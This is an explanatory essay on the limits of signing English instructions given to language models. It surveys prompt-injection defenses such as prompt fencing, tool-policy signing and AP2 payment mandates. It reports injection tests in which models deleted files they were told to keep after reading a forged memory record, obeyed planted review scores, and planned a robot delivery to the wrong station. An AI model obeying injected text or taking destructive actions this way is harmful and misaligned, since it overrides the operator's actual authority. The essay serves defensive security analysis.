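# Why signing natural-language instructions cannot bind what they mean

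## What a signature proves and what lies between signed text and a model's action

A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the message. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed the message and that it hasn't changed since. The US government's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (NIST, 2024) lists email, funds transfer and software distribution among the uses.

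A payment order or a program file has a format that largely determines how the receiving computer will process it. English sentences have no such format, yet people use them to instruct language models, programs that generate text and, when other software connects them to tools, can pay out money, send messages or delete files. An operator who worries about tampering can sign those instructions like any other data. The signature provides byte integrity, meaning that the bytes that arrive are the bytes the operator signed. People disagree about whether it can also provide semantic integrity, so that what the instruction means, or what it makes its reader do, arrives unchanged too. Some think operators should sign the text and do no more. Others think operators should sign rules with fixed fields, which ordinary code can test, and still others rely on the model itself to keep to the meaning.

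For example, the manager of an online shop wants a language model to handle complaints, so she writes and signs one instruction: "Refund customers up to $100 if the item arrived damaged."

### Hashing, signing and verifying

A signature scheme consists of three procedures. Key generation produces a private key and a public key, pk. Signing takes the private key and a message m and returns a signature σ. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature and returns one of two answers:

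Verify(pk, m, σ) = accept or reject

Signing algorithms work on short inputs, so the signer's computer first hashes the message. A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest of fixed length, and a good one makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest. ML-DSA, the algorithm in the NIST standard, hashes the public key, joins that digest to the message, hashes the two together and signs the result. The verifier, the program that checks the signature, repeats the hashing on the message it received. If the message differs by even one bit, the check fails. The digest doesn't measure how much a change matters, so adding a space to the end of the manager's sentence invalidates her signature just as changing $100 to $1,000 does.

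The standard definition of security goes back to Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*. They ranked attackers by what they have to work with. The weakest knows only the public key. The strongest can ask the real signer for signatures on any messages he likes, choosing each one in the light of the signatures he already has. This is less far-fetched than it sounds: they point to the notary public, who must sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. They also ranked what an attacker might achieve, from computing the private key down to "existential forgery", a valid signature on at least one message that the signer never signed. A secure scheme denies the strongest attacker even that smallest success. In other words, without the private key nobody can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing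 many signed ones. If the attacker has collected signatures on messages m₁ to m_q and then puts forward a pair (m*, σ*), the requirement is that

Pr[ Verify(pk, m*, σ*) = accept, and m* is not among m₁ … m_q ] is negligible,

where "negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the keys grow longer. ML-DSA aims a little higher still, since an attacker should not even manage a second valid signature on a message that the signer has already signed.

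This definition does not depend on what a message means. Goldwasser and colleagues treat every message as a string of zeros and ones, and a forged signature on gibberish counts as a break just as one on a contract does. They also note that obtaining a genuine signature and showing it to others is not forgery, just as it isn't with an authentic handwritten signature. So if a colleague finds the manager's signed sentence a year later and gives it to a different model, the colleague has forged nothing, and the signature still verifies.

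The guarantee holds only if somebody has established that the public key belongs to the manager, and NIST asks for separate assurances of identity and of possession of the private key. The cryptography must also be sound. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on December 5, 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and include ML-DSA. Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on ML-DSA a few days before, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) quotes a review panel as saying that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Even if nobody could ever break the signature scheme, it would still not settle what the signed instructions mean.

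Some designers of signature standards have stated this limit explicitly. *XML Signature Syntax and Processing Version 1.1* (Bartel, Boyer and colleagues, 2013) describes how to sign XML, a text format that marks up data with named tags. The method hashes each piece of data, puts the digests in a list, and then hashes and signs the list. This associates a key with bytes. Bartel and colleagues write that the specification does not settle how keys belong to persons or institutions, "nor the meaning of the data being referenced and signed". They warn that it is not sufficient by itself when people want to use signed documents as a basis for agreement with one another. For example, an application might add its own attribute to a document to express that a certain signer vouches for it. The application then has to know what vouching means and what to do about it. Splitting the work this way also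 creates a weakness called signature wrapping, in which the verifier checks one part of a document and the application acts on another.

### From a wish to an action

Several conversions lie between what the manager wants and what the shop pays out.

| Step | In the shop | Does the signature fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | The manager wants to compensate customers fairly at modest cost | No |
| Wording | She settles on ten words | Only as the bytes that encode them |
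| Bytes | The sentence becomes 55 bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding | Yes |
| Characters | A program decodes the bytes into letters, digits and a dollar sign | Yes, if both sides decode alike |
| Tokens | The model's tokenizer cuts the text into numbered pieces | Only for a given tokenizer |
| Context | The model also receives a returns policy, an order record and a complaint | No |
| Model | One version of one model processes all of it | No |
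| Sampled output | The model produces a request to pay $80 | No |
| Action | The shop's payment software transfers $80 | No |

The model receives only tokens, not the characters themselves, and the same characters can produce different tokens in different models. The context is everything the model reads besides the signed instruction, and in a working system it is often far longer.

The output involves chance. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, describe a language model as a function Q that gives a probability for the next token, given all the tokens so far. The probabilities are deterministic, but the token that the software then picks is random. (Their tokens are single bits, for simplicity; a larger vocabulary changes nothing here.) If x stands for everything that the model reads and u₁, u₂ and so on for the tokens of its output,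 the chance of a whole output is a product:

P(u | x) = Q(u₁ | x) × Q(u₂ | x, u₁) × Q(u₃ | x, u₁, u₂) × …

Ordinary software then looks for a tool request in the output and carries it out. Many different outputs can lead to the same payment, so the chance of a given action is the sum of the chances of all the outputs that trigger it. With the ingredients written separately, what the shop does is a draw from

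P(action | model, tokens of the message, context, settings)

The settings include the sampling temperature, a number that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. The manager's signature covers only the message and nothing else to the right of the bar, and σ does not appear in the formula. The verifier finishes before the model starts. The model then receives one long run of tokens that contains both the manager's sentence and the customer's complaint, with nothing cryptographic separating them.

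Suppose that, for one complaint, the outputs leading to an $80 refund have a combined probability of 0.97 and those leading to a $100 refund have 0.03. Then about three runs in a hundred will refund $100, even with the same signed text, context and model. An agent that takes many steps to complete a task samples an output this way at each step, and the result of each tool request is added to the context for the next.

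The signature on the refund sentence shows that the signed text included the $100 limit and the condition about damage, and that whoever signed it had the manager's key. But the limit could apply to each item, each order or each customer. A dented box around an intact kettle may or may not count as a damaged item. "Refund" could mean that a payment is required or only that it is allowed, and a customer whose broken mug cost $30 might get $30 or, on a clumsy reading, $100. The sentence does not specify what proof the customer must send, when the instruction expires, or which shop and model it is for. Better drafting would close some of these gaps, and the signature would protect the added words too. But however well the instruction is drafted, the manager's signature today cannot cover a complaint that arrives next month.

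### Three senses of "meaning"

When people ask whether an instruction's meaning has survived, they may be asking about its intent, its plain meaning or its effect. The *intent* is what the signer wanted to bring about. The *plain meaning* is what a competent reader of the language would take the words to mean. The *effect* is what the words make a given model do. According to the formula, this is a probability distribution over actions that changes with the context.

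The manager's intent, the plain meaning of her words, and their effect can easily differ. If she wanted to spend at most $100 on any one customer but forgot to write "per customer", the plain meaning has already departed from her intent before any machine is involved. If the model refunds $100 for the $30 mug, the effect has departed from the plain meaning. A model might also withhold a refund from someone who has reported five broken items in a week, guessing that the manager would not want to pay. It may then have served her intent by going against her words. Whether that is a success depends on which sense of meaning the system was supposed to protect, so a claim to "semantic integrity" has little content until somebody specifies which sense must be preserved and how closely.

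A signature helps most with the plain meaning of a text. It settles what the words were, and people who share a language can then argue about how to read them. It is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because signing software will sign any file it receives and the key's owner may never have read it. It secures only one of the several inputs that determine the effect.

### Why the verdict cannot depend on the reader

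A verifier checks a signature using only the key, the message and the signature itself. If those three stay the same, so does the result, even if a different model reads the message or the same model reads it alongside different input. Either change can alter what the model does, and the signer may have wanted one action but not the other. The verifier accepts a valid signature in both cases, so acceptance cannot show that the model did what the signer wanted.

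In the shop, this can happen without an attacker. On Monday the model's context includes a returns policy that does not count damage to packaging, and on Tuesday a colleague replaces it with one that does. A customer with a dented box would get nothing on Monday and $40 on Tuesday, and the manager's signature is valid on both days.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove a similar result about truth for archives of personal records. They show that no verifier whose only evidence is a correctly signed statement can decide, in every possible world, whether the statement is true. The proof compares two worlds with the same keys, the same signed bytes and the same inputs to the verifier. The statement is true in one world, and the signer is mistaken in the other. They treat a mistaken meaning inside a correctly labeled record as a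 separate kind of failure, which their security guarantee does not cover. Their construction still applies if one replaces "the statement is true" with "the reader does what the signer intended".

Designers of digital credentials, such as signed diplomas that people carry on their phones, have also had to separate checking a signature from interpreting what was signed. *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (Suzuki and Abe, 2026) divides the handling of a credential into signature verification, semantic interpretation and validation. Verification confirms where a sequence of bytes came from but does not establish what the bytes assert. It gives the same result for the same data and key, whoever performs it and for whatever purpose. Interpretation uses a shared vocabulary to determine which institution awarded which degree to whom. Validation then applies the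 receiving party's own policy, so one employer may accept a diploma that another rejects. W3C, the body that sets web standards, warns in its specification for such credentials, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), that a credential can be verifiable without its claims being true, and that verifiers have to apply their own rules before relying on those claims.

Plain English is harder to interpret than a credential, which uses a published vocabulary that two careful interpreters should read the same way. Nobody has written down a vocabulary for the refund sentence, and the model is its interpreter. Suzuki and Abe observe that a party who delegates interpretation must then trust the interpreter as well. Giving a signed English instruction to a language model seems to be a clear case of this.

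The argument assumes only that the action depends on something the verifier does not receive. It does not require a flaw in the cryptography, a dishonest party or a theory of meaning. It shows that the same signed text can lead to different actions, but not how often it will. A model could conceivably handle the manager's sentence properly in every context. A valid signature would then be an excellent sign that the right action was about to follow, but only because the model was reliable, and the evidence for that reliability would have to come from observing the model's behavior.

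A signature can also cover more than the message. ML-DSA accepts a small extra input, confusingly named "context", which is unrelated to the documents a model reads. *Package mldsa*, the documentation for the Go programming language's implementation, describes it as a string of at most 255 bytes, empty by default, that distinguishes signatures made for different purposes. The signer and verifier have to agree on it. Other designs sign much more. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) deals with relays that sit between an agent and its model provider and could alter the traffic. In its design, a gateway signs the session, the turn, a digest of the request and a digest of the tool calls in the model's response. The relay can still read everything but can no longer change those parts undetected. This places a signature close to the final action and ties the tool calls to the request that came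 before. The response's prose is left unsigned because it does not determine what the software executes.

One can also change the message being signed. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, the operator signs a structured encoding of the mission. This encoding controls the robot, and the English request is kept on file as an explanation for people. The signed message is much less ambiguous as a result, but someone or something must first translate the English into the encoding correctly.

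A more radical idea is to loosen the signature itself. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines signatures that still verify after small changes to the message, with an explicit rule for which messages count as close. To count two sentences as close whenever they mean the same thing, somebody would first have to write that rule in a form a computer can apply. Even then, the result would depend only on the texts and the key, so the two situations in the shop would get the same result as before.

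Signing the whole context is difficult because some of it doesn't exist when the manager signs. She signs in March and the customer complains in June, so another key would have to sign the complaint, the policy and the order record when the model reads them. A sufficiently complete record, including the model's version, settings and random numbers, would in principle let an auditor rerun the computation and confirm that this output came from those inputs. The auditor would then know how the shop came to pay $40 for a dented box, but would still have to ask the manager whether she had meant the shop to do so.

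## The case for signing the text of instructions

People who want operators to sign instructions want a way to check who wrote them. Suppose a customer's complaint contains a line, supposedly from the manager, raising the refund limit to $1,000. The words alone do not show whether she wrote it, but software could check for her signature before the model reads anything. Supporters of signing generally accept that a signature does not control what the model does next.

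### What wording cannot show

In prompt injection, text from an untrusted source enters a model's context, and the model treats it as an instruction. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes an office agent that is working through some documents when it meets a request to find login credentials as part of a system check. The company's own software might have added the request, or a stranger might have planted it in a document, and the words would be the same either way. On this view, a smarter model would not help, because the text does not show who added it.

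Tests of models give the premise some support. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, reports that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, and that training them to rank instructions by source reduces the risk without removing it. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) planted a forged record, marked as having high authority, in the memory of a file-management agent. It contained an instruction to delete files that the agent was instructed to preserve in another record. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all issued the delete command in every one of 150 trials.

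That was the worst case, with one effective wording and a system prompt that did not forbid deletion. Across 50 wordings and 29 models, the average was 1.2% under the scoring rule Leong fixed in advance and 12.9% under a broader rule Leong chose afterwards. But in a further test, all ten models also obeyed a casual request that gave a reason for the deletion and claimed no authority, so a filter for false claims of authority would not have caught it.

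Even good filters make some mistakes. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, cites one with false-positive and false-negative rates below 1% on a standard benchmark. At 1%, a shop that gets 10,000 honest complaints a month would still block about 100 of them, and an attacker who gets through once in a hundred attempts can keep trying. A signature check has no such error rate to exploit. Peh therefore describes signing as turning the defense into a "deterministic cryptographic problem", in which the same input always gives the same answer and rewording a message doesn't help the attacker.

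Rajagopalan and Rao compare their design to fail-stop processors, in which a simple checker halts unreliable hardware before it can pass on a wrong result. In their design, the model can propose anything, and a program with fixed rules decides whether to allow it. If models get better at resisting attacks, the operator gains that protection on top of the program's checks.

### Telling the model the result

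A program that has checked a signature can use the result in two ways. It can block the text or the tool call regardless of the model's judgment, or it can label the text and leave the model to act on the label.

The earliest proposal, *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), relied entirely on the model and used no cryptography. It replaced a sensitive command in an authorized user's request with a secret nonsense word. In the test, the command was "delete", and one copy of GPT-4 rewrote the request to use the secret word, whether the user had said "delete" or "erase" or had only hinted at it. Suo prompted or trained a second model to answer the secret word with a code for real deletion, and the ordinary word with a code for an invalid command. A stranger's email asking for deletion would contain the ordinary word, so the second model would answer with the code for an invalid command.

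The rewriting step worked in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the phrasing. Neither a prompted GPT-4 nor a fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B, a small open model, acted on any unsigned command. GPT-4 acted on every signed one, and ChatGLM-6B on between 73% and 100% of them. Suo gives no sample sizes, though a score of 96.67% would fit 29 out of 30. The secret word is a password unconnected to the rest of the sentence, so it cannot reveal that somebody changed which file to delete. Anyone who learns the word can also use it, and Suo acknowledges that the method depends on it not leaking.

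Peh's design uses real signatures. The application cuts the prompt into segments and attaches a few fields to each: its type, its source, the time and a trust rating. If C is the content of a segment and M is these fields in alphabetical order, the signature is

σ = Sign(sk, H(C ‖ M))

where sk is the private key, H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. In the shop, the software would rate the manager's sentence "trusted" and the complaint "untrusted", then sign both. A gateway checks every signature before the model receives anything, and it rejects the whole prompt if one fails. If they all pass, the model gets the segments with their ratings and an added instruction to obey only the trusted ones and treat the rest as data.

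Peh tested this in October 2025 by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score restaurant reviews, half of which contained a planted instruction to give a particular score. Without the fences, the attack worked 141 times out of 150 on Claude and 119 out of 150 on Gemini, but it failed all 300 times with them. Signing and checking took about two milliseconds per request.

The signatures had little to do with this striking result. The planted orders sat inside segments that the application itself had rated untrusted and signed, so the gateway found valid signatures and let the segments through. The models then ignored the orders because of the ratings and the added instruction. Peh did not test the same tags without signatures, and they might well have worked equally well. The signatures matter when somebody forges a segment with a trusted rating. Peh tried that once, and the gateway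 rejected it. Peh concedes that fencing "addresses authentication but not interpretation" and that models may still obey untrusted content. Peh also concedes that 300 attempts with so few kinds of attack are only a proof of concept.

Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, propose something similar as an industry standard. Their software computes an integrity hash from each input's origin, content and metadata, and puts it in a tag around the text. Operators decide how to respond, and might log the details of an input with a valid hash and reject one with an invalid hash. Neelou and colleagues liken the scheme to request signing with a key that sender and receiver share. The key is needed because anyone who alters the text can compute a new plain hash for it. The context also includes instructions for the model to distrust whatever is inside the tags. *A2AS* reports no experiments,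 and acknowledges that models may interpret these rules differently, that small models may not reason well enough to follow them, and that a badly written policy can create a false sense of security.

Labels made of text are also easy to lose. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) asked eleven models to approve or refuse 40 risky actions, each with a note saying that the action was authorized. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the actions when the note included a warning that this claim was unverified, and 60% without the warning. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 9% and 98%. The warning can disappear even if no attacker removes it. When Hu had models compress such notes for an agent's memory, between 36% and 90% of the results lost the warning's meaning, depending on the model.

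The warning had little effect on some models, and Mistral-7B approved everything with or without it. Telling models to distrust unverified claims worked for some, but others remained vulnerable or began refusing legitimate requests. Most of the models in this study are small and well behind the best current ones, so the percentages may not apply to those. But even an excellent model cannot follow a warning that an earlier summary has dropped. Hu recommends that software carry the status as structured data attached to the claim.

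### Refusing in code

Rajagopalan and Rao put the decision outside the model. The agent's software signs the user's starting prompt together with a policy: a set A of resources that the agent may use, a set D that it may not, and constraints such as read-only access. As the agent breaks the job into smaller tasks it writes new prompts. Each one carries its parent's signature, the text of the original request and a policy of its own, which the software works out from those of the parent, the tool and the organization:

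A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org

D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org

The child also gets the strictest of the constraints. Intersecting the allowed lists cannot add a resource, and taking the union of the denied lists cannot remove one, so permissions can never grow. If π(P) stands for everything that prompt P permits, then π(P_j) ⊆ π(P_i) whenever P_j descends from P_i. A program in front of each tool looks up the caller's public key, verifies the signature and combines the policies. It refuses the call if the resource is on the denied list or missing from the allowed one.

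Suppose the manager's policy lets the agent read orders and issue refunds of up to $100, but denies it access to card numbers. A line in a complaint causes the model to write a subtask that exports card numbers. The agent's software signs every subtask with the agent's key, so this one has a valid signature. But the subtask inherits the manager's restriction, so the program that controls access to the database blocks the call. If the line instead causes the model to treat an intact kettle as broken, the refund goes through because the policy allows it.

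Rajagopalan and Rao accept this limit. Their method does not "verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions", and they name policy writing as its biggest limitation, because the software will enforce a bad policy just as it enforces a good one. They report 100% detection and no false alarms across six categories of attack, but give neither the number of trials nor the models. The detection rate needs trials to support it, but the result about shrinking permissions follows from set theory.

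*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that signs the model's tool requests instead of the instructions behind them. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Software turns each request into a manifest, which records the task, the tool, the scope of access and the time. A policy program tests the manifest, and a protected module signs it only if it passes every rule, using a key the model never holds. Another program verifies the signature just before the tool runs and enters the manifest in a log that reveals later edits.

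They tried this with GPT-5.3, LLaMA-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, on synthetic batches of up to 50,000 manifests. In four simulated settings, including a hospital and a bank, the system rejected between 98.7% and 99.4% of the bad manifests. They then switched off one component at a time. Without signing, the share of bad manifests that got through rose from 0.8% to 18.7%, so the policy rules alone were not enough. The experiment would be hard to repeat because the list of settings has the placeholder "specify actual value" instead of the sampling temperature. Only about 80% of verifications succeeded, and they attribute the failures largely to delays before every component received notice that a key was no longer valid.

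Leong tested a gate placed in front of both the model's context and its tools. The gate rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before the model could read them, and the agent removed no file outside the permitted scope in all 1,350 trials. Leong presents this as a test that the code works as intended, not as an estimate of how well it would resist an attacker who adapts. In a separate experiment on 37 models, with attacks spread over several turns, replacing unsigned content with a notice cut the rate of deletion commands from 45.2% to 2.5%.

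AI companies already use a limited form of code enforcement. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs the blocks of reasoning that Claude produces, so that its servers can recognize them when a customer's software sends them back. Google's service returns an error if a request to Gemini 3 Pro lacks a required signature of this kind. These signatures protect the model's earlier output rather than instructions, and outsiders cannot check them.

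A shop cannot refuse all unsigned text, however, because its model has to read customers' complaints, which are unsigned. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a design in which untrusted text can enter the context without gaining authority. Software checks the signature on each stored memory, looks up how far to trust it and passes it to the model with a label. Before a sensitive action, a gate reads the label directly and ignores the model's account of which memories it used. A to-do item from outside can therefore appear in the prompt, but it cannot determine who receives a payment.

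### Forgery, alteration and replay

As long as the keys stay secret and the verifier works, signing nearly eliminates the threat of forgery or alteration in transit. Replay, the reuse of a genuine signed message, is harder to stop because old signatures still verify. To prevent it, the signer has to include something that expires, and the verifier has to check it.

Rajagopalan and Rao include a sequence number, the time and the session's identity. Every tool call carries the session's current number, which then goes up by one, and the checking program rejects any call with the wrong number. Jamshidi and colleagues sign the time and accept a manifest only within a fixed window. When they turned this check off, the share of replays caught fell from 99.1% to 22.8%. Peh also signs the time, but the published verification procedure never compares it with a clock, so an old segment would still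 pass.

An attacker can reuse a genuine request until its time window closes, unless the verifier remembers which requests it has seen. Jamshidi and colleagues put the chance of a successful replay at no more than ε/T, where T is the length of the window and ε is the uncertainty in the timing. This cannot be the whole risk, because the bound shrinks as the window gets longer, even though a longer window gives an attacker more time.

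One-time numbers don't suit every message either. The manager wants the shop to apply her refund instruction to thousands of complaints, but a one-time number would make it invalid after the first. It makes more sense to give the instruction an expiry date and the shop's name, and to put a one-time number on each payment request.

### Which step is deterministic

In all the designs with real signatures, the signature check is deterministic. They differ in how much they leave to the model after that.

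| Design | What the signature covers | Who checks it | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suo | Nothing; a secret word replaces the command | The model | Recognizing the secret word |
| Neelou and colleagues | Each input's origin, content and metadata | The operator's software | Respecting the tags and the rules about them |
| Peh | Each segment, with its rating and time | A gateway | Respecting the ratings |
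| Rajagopalan and Rao | A prompt, its ancestry and its policy | A program at each tool | Choosing well among permitted actions |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | A tool request and its time | A program in front of the tool | Asking for the right thing |

A deterministic check can also be wrong every time. If the shop's software mistakenly rates a complaint as trusted and signs it, the gateway will accept it on every run. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) reports experiments in which injected text corrupted 129 requirement lists before signing, and all 129 passed verification.

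Rajagopalan and Rao use "deterministic" even more loosely. They suggest an optional language model that scores how far a new prompt has drifted from the user's original request, and they call this score deterministic. They class this layer as advisory in one table, but in another they list drift among the attacks that cryptography guards against. Even if the model always gives the same pair of texts the same score, rewording a prompt can still change the score, and signing was supposed to avoid this weakness of filters.

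Working systems can also perform worse than the mathematics predicts. Jamshidi and colleagues put the chance of accepting a forged manifest at no more than 2^−λ, where λ is the signature's security level. For any modern scheme, that is far too small to observe, yet their complete system accepted 0.8% of bad manifests. Those errors must have come from the rules, the timing or the code around the signature.

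Leong's gate made no such errors, but it has a more basic weakness. In 42 trials, Leong gave a deputy, an agent acting for someone else, a valid token for a limited set of files. In 31 of those trials, the deputy caused deletions within that set. Every check worked, but none could establish whether anyone wanted those files deleted.

In the designs that enforce the most, the text of the instructions has surprisingly little effect on enforcement. Rajagopalan and Rao's program blocks the export of card numbers by comparing the name of a resource with a signed list. Without the optional drift score, it would make the same decision if the English part of the prompt were blank.

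## The case for signing rules that code can check

Some people argue that if a program guards a tool by comparing fields, the operator might as well sign those fields. They think a signature can bind meaning as long as the signed language has public, fixed rules of evaluation. English has no such rules, so they think the operator's instruction should be translated into a language that does before anyone signs.

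### What a signed rule settles

Suppose the signed message M consists of constraints c₁ to c_n. Each constraint belongs to a published type. The definition of the type includes a procedure E, which takes the constraint and a proposed action a and returns true or false. Together, the constraints define a set of actions:

Permitted(M) = { a : E₁(c₁, a) = true, …, E_n(c_n, a) = true }

The signature fixes the constraints and the published standard fixes the procedures, so everyone who follows the standard gets the same set. We can reasonably call this set the meaning of M. It is much like the plain meaning of a sentence, except that two competent readers should never disagree about it.

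Along with the key, message and signature, the verifier receives the action after the model proposes it and before anyone carries it out. If the model proposes a forbidden purchase in three runs out of a hundred, the verifier rejects it all three times, whatever the cause. The model can still choose badly among the permitted actions.

### AP2's move from a sentence to constraints

The main example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases made by software agents. Google announced it on September 16, 2025, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. In AP2, a mandate is a signed authorization that lets an agent make a purchase. AP2's *Executive Summary* argues that trust cannot rest only on interpreting the "ambiguous, probabilistic outputs" of a language model, and that payments need deterministic proof of what the user intended.

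The first version only partly met this standard. It had an "intent mandate" for purchases made in the user's absence, and the sample in AP2's documentation for version 0.1 contains the sentence "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". The sample's fields for merchants and product codes are empty, and it has no field for a price. One field requires the shoes to be refundable, and another gives an expiry time. The documentation then shows a cart with a single item, "Cool Shoes Max", for $120. Code could check the expiry time and the refund terms, but somebody would have to read the sentence and look at the shoes to determine whether they were red, cool and the right size.

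The sentence might not even be the shopper's own. AP2's *Core Concepts* lists "the agent's natural language understanding of the user's prompt" among the contents of an intent mandate. A version of the data types for the programming language Rust, documented on docs.rs, makes this description a required field that the user confirms. With an early sample agent, any price limit went unsigned. Its instructions, reproduced on the blog ArthurChiao, were to leave guidance on price out of the mandate, presumably because the merchant would see it.

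Google released version 0.2 of AP2 on April 28, 2026. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported that Google donated the protocol the same day to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The new mandates contain constraints and have no field for a description of what the user wants. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires anyone who defines a new kind of constraint to supply a unique type, a schema listing its fields and an evaluation algorithm. Verifiers must run these algorithms in deterministic code, even if a language model handles their other work.

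The simplest constraints are comparisons. In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an amount range has a currency, a maximum and an optional minimum. A payment passes if it is in that currency and within the range. Other constraints limit who may receive the money, which card the agent may use, when it may pay and how much it may spend in total over repeated purchases. To enforce the total, the verifier must keep a record of earlier payments, because the new amount plus everything already spent must not exceed the budget.

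The rule for the contents of a cart is more complicated. In the example in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, a user wants one pair of shoes, in either a red or a blue style, and one pair of socks. Let d_i be the quantity that requirement i calls for, and q_j the quantity of product j in the cart. The cart passes if the verifier can assign products to requirements, with x_ij units of product j going to requirement i, so that

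Σ_j x_ij = d_i for every i, and Σ_i x_ij = q_j for every j

where x_ij must be zero unless product j is on the list of acceptable items for requirement i. The first condition says that the user gets everything she asked for, and the second that nothing is left over. Red shoes and socks pass. If the agent adds the blue shoes as well, the cart fails.

### Open and closed mandates

AP2 has separate mandates for the cart and the payment, and each can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorizes one particular purchase and contains a hash of the final cart, which the merchant signs. An open mandate contains constraints and does not yet refer to a particular purchase.

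In the direct mode, which AP2 also calls "human present", the agent assembles a cart, and the user looks at it and signs the closed mandates herself. In the autonomous mode, or "human not present", she signs open mandates and leaves. When the agent later finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The open mandates name the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the matching private key. The sample mandates in the documentation are valid for an hour.

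The merchant then checks the cart, and the provider of the payment credentials, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment. Each verifies the chain of signatures, confirms that the closed mandate keeps any values fixed in the open one, and evaluates the constraints. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires verifiers to treat any constraint they don't recognize as failed. A dishonest merchant might skip the cart check to profit from the sale, but the signed records could expose this in a dispute.

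The user signs on a "trusted surface", a screen that shows her the contents of the mandate, confirms her identity (for example, by fingerprint) and creates the signature. AP2 prohibits using a language model here. The surface could be a wallet app, a browser, a phone's operating system or a deterministic part of the agent's own application. In one variant, the agent's provider signs with its own key instead of the user's, and verifiers have to trust that the provider asked her.

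AP2's designers took these precautions because they think nobody can currently prevent prompt injection. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker. If an agent picks a bad product because of hostile text, the constraints still limit the damage.

They do not remove it entirely. A hijacked agent could try to use the same open mandate for two purchases at once, each of which would pass on its own. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the first attempt, and suggests keeping the agent's key behind deterministic code that could enforce this. However, payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to, so the user depends partly on whoever built the agent to prevent this.

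### The shoe request, field by field

Suppose the shopper wants cool red shoes in her size that she can return, for at most $150. Under version 0.2, her agent could search several shops, pick three pairs and draft open mandates that allow it to buy one of them.

| Her words | In the mandates | What a verifier can decide |
|---|---|---|
| "red shoes" | The product codes of three pairs, with a quantity of one | Whether the cart contains exactly one of the listed products |
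| "in my size" | No separate field, though a product code can stand for a single size | Whether the code is on the list |
| "at most $150" | An amount range with a maximum of 15,000 cents | Whether the payment is $150 or less |
| "able to return them" | No standard constraint | Nothing, unless somebody defines one |
| "cool" | Nothing | Nothing |

The price limit is preserved best, and it is more precise in the fields than in her sentence. The range applies to the final payment, so a pair for $145 with $10 shipping would fail the check. She might have meant the price of the shoes alone, but she can see before she signs that shipping counts.

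Returns are harder to check because version 0.2 has no constraint for refundability, although the old intent mandate had a yes-or-no field for it. The merchant's signed cart in the sample includes a return policy as text, "30-day returns". Somebody could define a constraint that sets a minimum number of days, and an algorithm that compares it with a number in the cart. Merchants would then have to state their policies as numbers and update their verifiers to recognize the new constraint type. A verifier that hadn't been updated would return an error, and the agent could bring the shopper back to approve the cart herself, as AP2's *Flow Examples* describes.

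"Cool" is a different problem, because no obvious algorithm tests for it. Any verifier could check a constraint that requires an average customer rating of 4.5 stars, but that would select popular shoes rather than cool ones. AP2 does allow somebody to judge coolness before the signature. The agent picks three pairs that it considers cool, and the shopper looks at them on the trusted surface. If she approves, the verifier only has to check whether the pair in the cart is one of the three. In the direct mode she doesn't need a list, since she can judge the final cart herself.

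The mandates also contain details she never mentioned, including the permitted shops, the expiry time and the key of the agent that may use the mandates. A form with required fields at least forces somebody to decide each one.

### The same idea for robots

*AuthGuard-R*, the design in which a robot's operator signs a structured mission, covers more kinds of action than shopping. The mission lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, numerical limits such as speed, and an expiry time. It can also make permissions depend on the current state, for example by allowing an action before the robot picks up a package but forbidding it after delivery.

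In its main example, a hospital robot has to take a package of medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 by 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice redirecting all deliveries to Station 103. The language model that plans the route follows the notice and proposes a safe trip to the wrong station. A safety check would approve this plan because the robot would not hit anything, but the authorization program compares the destination with the signed mission and rejects it. Camera input can influence the plan, but only an authenticated person can change the destination, so if the notice is genuine, the operator can sign a new mission for Station 103.

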